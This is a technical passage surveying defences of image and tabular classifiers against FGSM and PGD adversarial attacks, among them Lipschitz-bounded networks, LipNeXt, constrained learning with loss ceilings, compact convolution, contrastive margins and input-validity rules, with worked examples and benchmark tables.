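A bounded slope also doesn't stop FGSM from stepping over errors. In the earlier one-feature example, the margin was 0.2 − 2δ + 2.5δ², and the network made errors for δ between about 0.12 and 0.68. The slope never exceeds 7 in size within the budget of 1, so dividing the margin by 7 gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1. FGSM still jumps to δ = 1 and misses the errors. The guarantee correctly rules out errors for changes of up to 0.2/7, or about 0.03, but that is only about a quarter of the distance to the nearest error.

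Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that a real constraint can reduce L by a larger factor than it reduces the margins. On CIFAR-100, the median Lipschitz constant of a layer fell from 2.17 to 0.80. For a residual block with two such layers and an ordinary skip connection, the bound falls from 1 + 2.17² = 5.7 to 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. Over three such blocks, the bound falls 42-fold, and ResNet-18 has eight blocks. The margin parameter, which they chose to give the two networks equal loss on a margin-based measure, fell about 23-fold, from 23.4 to 1.00. The ratio of margin to bound therefore improved, in line with the better results under FGSM and PGD.

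The guarantee for these constrained networks is still tiny. Eight blocks with a bound of 1.64 could together amplify a change about 52 times. A margin of 1 would give a guaranteed radius of about 0.014, less than a hundredth of the length of an FGSM step at 8/255. The certificate therefore can't account for any resistance the networks showed at larger perturbations.

To get useful certificates, engineers train for large margins as well as a small L. Brau and colleagues describe a loss that is zero once the margin is large enough for the desired radius:

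loss = max(√2 × L × ε − margin, 0)

With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, an image with a margin of 0.15 has a loss of 0.05, and one with a margin of 0.3 has a loss of zero. Another option is to subtract a fixed amount from the true label's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that the loss is low only if the original score exceeds every other label's score by more than that amount. The network can't lower either loss by scaling up its scores, because the layers hold L fixed.

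### The cost in clean accuracy

Mild constraints seem to reduce clean accuracy little, if at all. The Parseval constraint raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, and lowered it by 0.3 on house numbers. Lassance and colleagues also found that Parseval training improved clean accuracy, whereas their own penalty reduced it slightly.

In Graf and colleagues' main experiments, the constrained networks had a test error of 21% on CIFAR-10, compared with 24% for the unconstrained networks. The errors were 52% and 54% on CIFAR-100, and both were 62% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The constrained networks did no worse partly because the team looked for the strictest limits that didn't raise the test error, and used the test images to find them. When they tightened the limits further, accuracy fell, and fell faster on the harder datasets.

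The constraint also changed which mistakes the networks made. On CIFAR-100, the constrained networks were more biased towards some classes, especially "chimpanzee", than the unconstrained ones. A network can therefore keep its overall accuracy while its predictions become less evenly spread across classes.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that networks with an exact limit and large certified margins often fail to fit even CIFAR-100 and do markedly worse on ImageNet. Most had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Their task is harder because an ordinary network can separate two similar images by amplifying the small differences between them, but a network with L = 1 can't.

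### Larger networks with exact limits

LipNeXt is a network designed to overcome this limit on size. Its optimiser moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. Computing the exact rotation for each step would be slow, so Hu and colleagues approximate it with the first few terms of a series, which works because the steps are small. The small errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the program resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

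LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the operations that combine neighbouring pixels in most image classifiers. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and, if the entry is −1, reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them.

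With these changes, Hu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, and accuracy kept improving as the networks grew. They report higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

That radius is about seven times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but an ImageNet photograph has many more pixels. At the common size of 224 by 224, it has 150,528 colour values, so an FGSM step with an ℓ2 length of 1 changes each by only 0.66/255. Against FGSM, the guarantee therefore covers almost the same change per value as a radius of 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. Finding out whether such a network withstands FGSM at the larger budgets that researchers normally use requires attacking it directly, preferably with PGD and AutoAttack as well.

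## Do limits on the robust loss, the features or the outputs help against FGSM?

Training with a ceiling on the loss produces networks that resist both FGSM and PGD, but it is a form of adversarial training because it still relies on attacked images. Limits on a network's internal features have greatly improved scores against FGSM, but most of the improvement disappeared under other attacks. Rules about which inputs or labels make sense can stop an attacker who ignores them, but an attacker who knows the rules can often cause an error without breaking them.

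### A ceiling on the loss

An engineer who trains on both clean and attacked images has to decide how much weight to give each. The right weight depends on the task, so finding it takes trial and error. Constrained optimisation lets the engineer set a target for one of the two losses instead. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, put the ceiling on the attacked images:

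minimise the clean loss, subject to: loss on attacked images ≤ c

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, put it on the clean images:

minimise the loss on attacked images, subject to: clean loss ≤ ρ

Both methods enforce the ceiling with a multiplier, a weight on the limited loss that rises while the loss is above the ceiling and falls when it is below. In Robey and colleagues' version, the multiplier ν starts at zero and training works as follows:

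1. For each image in a batch, take several gradient steps to find a change within ε that raises the loss, adding random noise at each step.
2. Compute the loss on the changed images and the loss on the originals.
3. Move the weights slightly against the gradient of (loss on changed images + ν × clean loss).
4. After all the batches, compute the average clean loss and replace ν with max(0, ν + η × (clean loss − ρ)), where η is a step size.

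Suppose ρ is 0.8, η is 0.5 and ν is currently 0.30. If the clean loss is 1.2, ν rises to 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, so the next round of training gives more weight to clean images. If that brings the clean loss down to 0.7, ν falls to 0.45.

Without the noise, step 1 is PGD, and with a single step of size ε it would be FGSM. The noise is there because Robey and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to training on changes drawn at random from a particular distribution that favours those with a high loss. Training therefore doesn't have to find the worst change for each image.

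They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and an ε of 8/255. The table also includes ALP and TRADES, two methods that limit how far the outputs move. Both train on attacked images and penalise the difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. ALP compares the scores, while TRADES compares the probabilities.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy (20 steps) |
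|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| FGSM examples | 72.6% | 49.7% | 40.7% |
| PGD examples | 83.8% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| ALP | 75.9% | 55.0% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 55.2% | 49.6% |
| Clean loss ≤ 0.5 | 86.0% | 54.4% | 48.4% |
| Clean loss ≤ 0.8 | 85.0% | 55.4% | 50.1% |
| Clean loss ≤ 1.0 | 82.1% | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 on the clean loss | 86.4% | 55.3% | 49.5% |

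With a ceiling of 0.8, the network was more accurate than the PGD-trained one by 1.2 points on clean images, 1.7 under FGSM and 2.0 under PGD. Limiting the outputs also gave slightly more robustness than PGD training, but lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The baseline's 0.01% accuracy under FGSM is surprisingly low, since Huang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 scored 23.7% at the same ε, but this doesn't affect the comparison between defences.

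These gains are small enough that a better-tuned competitor could erase them. Wong and colleagues' PGD-trained network had already reached 50.7% accuracy under a stronger version of PGD. On MNIST, at an ε of 0.3, the best constrained network had 97.7% accuracy under FGSM and 94.5% under ten-step PGD, compared with 95.5% and 93.1% for the PGD-trained network.

It is also unclear how much the multiplier contributes. Robey and colleagues conclude that adjusting it during training is essential, because no fixed weight they tried reached 51.7% under PGD. But the fixed weight of 0.1 did better than the ceiling of 0.5 on all three measures. It was also the smallest weight they tried, and accuracy under PGD generally rose as the weight fell, from 45.8% at a weight of 1.0. A smaller weight might have come closer to 51.7%.

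### What the ceiling guarantees

A network that meets an average target on its training images might miss it on new ones. Ordinary learning theory covers only the weighted total of the two losses, so one of them could still be too high. Robey and colleagues prove that their problem has a solution whose clean loss on new data exceeds ρ by at most a small sampling error. They assume, among other things, that the network is flexible enough and that there is enough data to estimate both losses well.

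Their guarantee covers clean accuracy, not robustness. Chamon and Ribeiro limit the loss on attacked images, but only for the attack that generates those images. To save time, they used PGD with five steps and no restarts, so a network can meet the limit and still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

Chamon and Ribeiro's experiment used Fashion-MNIST and tested only PGD, with 50 steps and 10 restarts. An ordinary ResNet-18 with 93.5% clean accuracy classified no images correctly at an ε of 0.04. Constrained networks trained at larger budgets were more robust but less accurate on clean images, and their accuracy still dropped abruptly as the perturbation grew. When they drew ε at random during training, accuracy fell more gradually and clean accuracy declined only slightly.

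*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) applied the same form of constraint to CIFAR-10 and reported a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD than adversarial training gave. The training budgets were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the usual 8/255 (about 0.03), and training took two to five times as many passes through the data. In one run, the multiplier climbed above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, so by the end the attacked images hardly influenced the weights. Further training on clean images alone made the network less robust, but it remained more robust than one trained on clean images from the start. The constraint may therefore matter mostly for its effect on the weights early in training.

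### Features of a fixed length

*Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution* (Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2017) limits the network's internal features instead of its loss. A feature vector is the row of numbers that a layer passes to the next one. In an ordinary network it can have any Euclidean length, so a small change to the image might move it a long way. One method in the paper rescales the last feature vector to a fixed length before the network computes its scores, which puts every image's features on a sphere. The other, compact convolution, does something similar at every layer by dividing each patch of its input by the patch's length and multiplying by a learned number.

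They argue that this makes the effect of FGSM grow more slowly with the number of features. For a linear score w·x, the altered image x + δ gives

w·(x + δ) / ‖x + δ‖ = w·x / ‖x + δ‖ + w·δ / ‖x + δ‖

The length ‖x + δ‖ grows roughly like √n, so the last term grows like √n instead of n. But the term before it, which comes from the original image, is divided by the same length, so the perturbation is as large relative to the score as before and the label changes at the same point. As with a small Lipschitz constant, shrinking the effect of an attack doesn't help if the margin shrinks equally.

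The FGSM results were nevertheless impressive. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, including those for label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The last column is for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow iterative method that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a wrong label.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Direct FGSM | FGSM images made on the baseline | Average Carlini–Wagner change |
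|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.277 |
| Label smoothing | 91.0% | 54.1% | 31.2% | 0.413 |
| Last features at fixed length | 91.4% | 63.7% | 32.6% | 0.717 |
| Compact convolution | 90.5% | 69.7% | 41.3% | 0.352 |
| Compact convolution and label smoothing | 90.5% | 76.8% | 41.5% | 0.471 |

Compact convolution appears almost five times as accurate as the baseline under direct FGSM, but there is strong evidence that its gradients are masked. FGSM images made on the baseline network fooled the compact network far more often than images made using its own gradients. Its accuracy under direct FGSM also fell only from 69.7% to 66.2% when the budget doubled to 16/255.

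The results of the two iterative attacks differ in the same way. DeepFool needed changes 39 times as long for compact convolution as for the baseline, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack needed changes only 27% longer and succeeded on 99.95% of images. Its average change of 0.352 is about a fifth of the ℓ2 length of an FGSM step at 8/255. These changes show that the network is much more fragile than its FGSM score suggests. Some may exceed 8/255 at individual pixels, so they don't prove that every image is vulnerable within the FGSM budget.

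Some of the improvement may be real. On FGSM images made using the baseline, compact convolution kept 41.3% accuracy, about 8 to 10 points more than the networks that used only label smoothing, fixed-length final features or a cap on each unit's output. On ImageNet, compact convolution improved clean accuracy by over 7 points, but raised accuracy under FGSM only from 10.1% to 12.7% at an ε of 1/255.

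Ranjan and colleagues also trained their networks on FGSM examples. After this training, the baseline architecture scored 71.5% under FGSM at 8/255, and compact convolution scored 76.8%. Both scores are far above the 50% to 56% scored by networks that withstand PGD. The baseline architecture also did better at 8/255 than at 4/255. Without a PGD test, the comparison doesn't show which network is more robust.

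None of these attacks was adapted to the defence. An adaptive attacker could start with Croce and Hein's scale-independent loss, in case the multipliers learned at each layer make the scores large enough to mask the gradient.

### Features that cluster by class

Contrastive training limits the distances between the features of different images. Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Their margin-based penalty is

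max(0, 0.5 − similarity) for two images of the same class

max(0, similarity − 0.1) for two images of different classes

The penalty is zero once all same-class pairs have a similarity above 0.5 and all other pairs have a similarity below 0.1. At a similarity of 0.3, two cat images add 0.2 to the penalty, and so do a cat image and a dog image. The penalty is meant to widen the gaps between classes so that a perturbation has less room to change the label.

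On CIFAR-100, with an ε of 0.02, the margin-trained ResNet-18 had 12.6% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 12.0% for the baseline. That is a difference of 60 out of 10,000 test images, which could easily come from the random starting weights. A version without explicit margins scored 20.4% at an ε of 0.01, compared with 19.7% for its baseline. A network that Wang and colleagues trained normally and then retrained with the contrastive loss did worse than the baseline, with 7.1% against 8.2% at an ε of 0.03.

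The experiments used only FGSM, with no attack adapted to the defence, and did not include adversarial training for comparison. But a stronger attack could hardly change the conclusion, because the networks already fail under FGSM. The penalty compares training images with each other, not with perturbed copies of themselves. Two cat images can have very similar features even if a small change to either one moves its features towards those of dog images.

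### Rules about labels and inputs

Some classifiers can give an image several labels at once, and rules about how the labels relate can then expose mistakes. Every cat is an animal, so a network that outputs "cat" but not "animal" has made a mistake. Melacci and colleagues have used rules of this kind to detect inconsistent predictions. If an attacker uses FGSM to raise the "cat" score for a photograph of a lorry but the "animal" score stays low, the system can reject the image.

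An attacker who knows the rule can raise both scores by using a loss that rewards "cat" and "animal" together and penalises "vehicle". The rule makes this harder, since one small change now has to move several scores, but a lorry labelled "cat" and "animal" still satisfies it. Such rules also can't help an ordinary single-label classifier, because a single label can't be inconsistent with itself.

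Other rules concern the inputs. Nearly any small change to a photograph gives another valid photograph, but a loan application has to add up. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, studied loan applications, network traffic, malware and web addresses. In the loan data, the amount L, the monthly interest rate R, the number of months T and the monthly payment I must satisfy

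I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has a payment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount by 1% and lowers the payment by 1%, the figures are no longer consistent and the bank's software can reject the application. Plain PGD failed for this reason. It fooled the loan network on 22.2% of applications and the network-traffic classifier on every example, but none of the altered inputs obeyed the rules for valid inputs. FGSM also ignores how the features are related, so it would very probably fail for the same reason.

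The attacker can simply choose a loan of $10,100 and recompute the payment as $335.46. More generally, the rules describe which inputs are valid, and a network can misclassify valid inputs too. Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks that search among them:

- **C-PGD** subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss that PGD maximises, and repairs any remaining violations after each step. It succeeded on 9.85% of loan applications and on none of the network traffic, where 360 rules pulled the gradient in different directions.
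- **MoEvA2** uses no gradients. It starts with many copies of a valid input, combines and alters them at random, and keeps those that come closest to fooling the network with a small change and no broken rules. It succeeded on 97.48% of the loan applications and on all of the network traffic.

The failure of the gradient attacks was therefore no evidence that the networks were robust.

### Engineered constraints as a defence

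Simonetto and colleagues then deliberately added rules by pairing important features and creating a new feature for each pair, equal to 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with these extra features and required valid inputs to have the correct value for each. The comparison with the average has no useful derivative, so a gradient attack has trouble keeping the new features consistent.

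The table shows how often MoEvA2 succeeded, so lower is better. The attack knew about the added features and rules.

| Model and data | No defence | Adversarial retraining | Engineered constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | 97.48% | 85.20% | 80.43% |
| Neural network, network traffic | 100% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Random forest, loans | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% |
| Random forest, network traffic | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% |
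| Random forest, malware | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% |
| Random forest, web addresses | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the constraints are as effective as adversarial retraining. That is a reasonable rough summary, although retraining was much better for the random forest on loans. For the loan network, using both defences lowered the attack's success rate to about 77%, compared with 82% for retraining alone on the same number of examples.

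Retraining here is also weaker than full adversarial training, because the team generated the adversarial examples from the original model and didn't renew them.

The engineered constraints seem to work partly by slowing the search. On the loan network, MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84% against a defended model, compared with 12 against the undefended one. The constraints also reduced C-PGD's success rate from 9.85% to zero, but this may be due to obfuscated gradients. An attacker could leave the added features out of the gradient step and recompute them afterwards, as with the loan payment. The experiments don't include FGSM, and a success rate of zero for a gradient attack would be weak evidence of robustness when a gradient-free search still succeeds four times out of five.

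### Training by projection

Engineers can also train a network without minimising a loss. Elser proposed such a method in 2019, and a more general framework followed in 2025. The method treats the weights and all the values inside the network as unknowns that must satisfy two groups of constraints. One group requires each layer's arithmetic to be correct, and the other requires every training image to get the right label. A projection moves the unknowns to the nearest values that satisfy one group. The method combines projections onto the two groups until it finds values that satisfy both.

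FGSM works on such a network as on any other, because it needs only the gradient of the trained network. There seem to be no published tests of these networks under FGSM or PGD. Like DL2's training-set constraints, the constraints here apply only at the training images, so they give no reason to expect robustness.

A classifier with two features shows why. Suppose its score is

s = 2x₁ − 1 + k(x₂ − 0.5)

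and that a positive score means class A. The training points are (1, 0.5), which belongs to class A, and (0, 0.5), which belongs to class B. Their scores are exactly 1 and −1 whatever the value of k, because x₂ is 0.5 in both. The training constraints therefore can't determine k, and since a projection changes the unknowns as little as possible, k stays wherever it started.

If k is 0, an FGSM step of 0.05 lowers the score of the first point from 1 to 0.9, and the label does not change. If k is 40, the same step lowers the score by 0.05 × (2 + 40) = 2.1, to −1.1, and the label changes. Both classifiers fit the training points perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent has the same weakness, because the gradient with respect to k is zero at both points.

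To protect the points, the engineer has to add a constraint that covers the inputs around them. For this classifier, it would be enough to require each point's score to lead by more than ε × (2 + |k|), which would rule out k = 40 at an ε of 0.05. A deep network has no such simple formula, so the engineer would have to bound its weights or train on attacked copies of the images, as in adversarial training.
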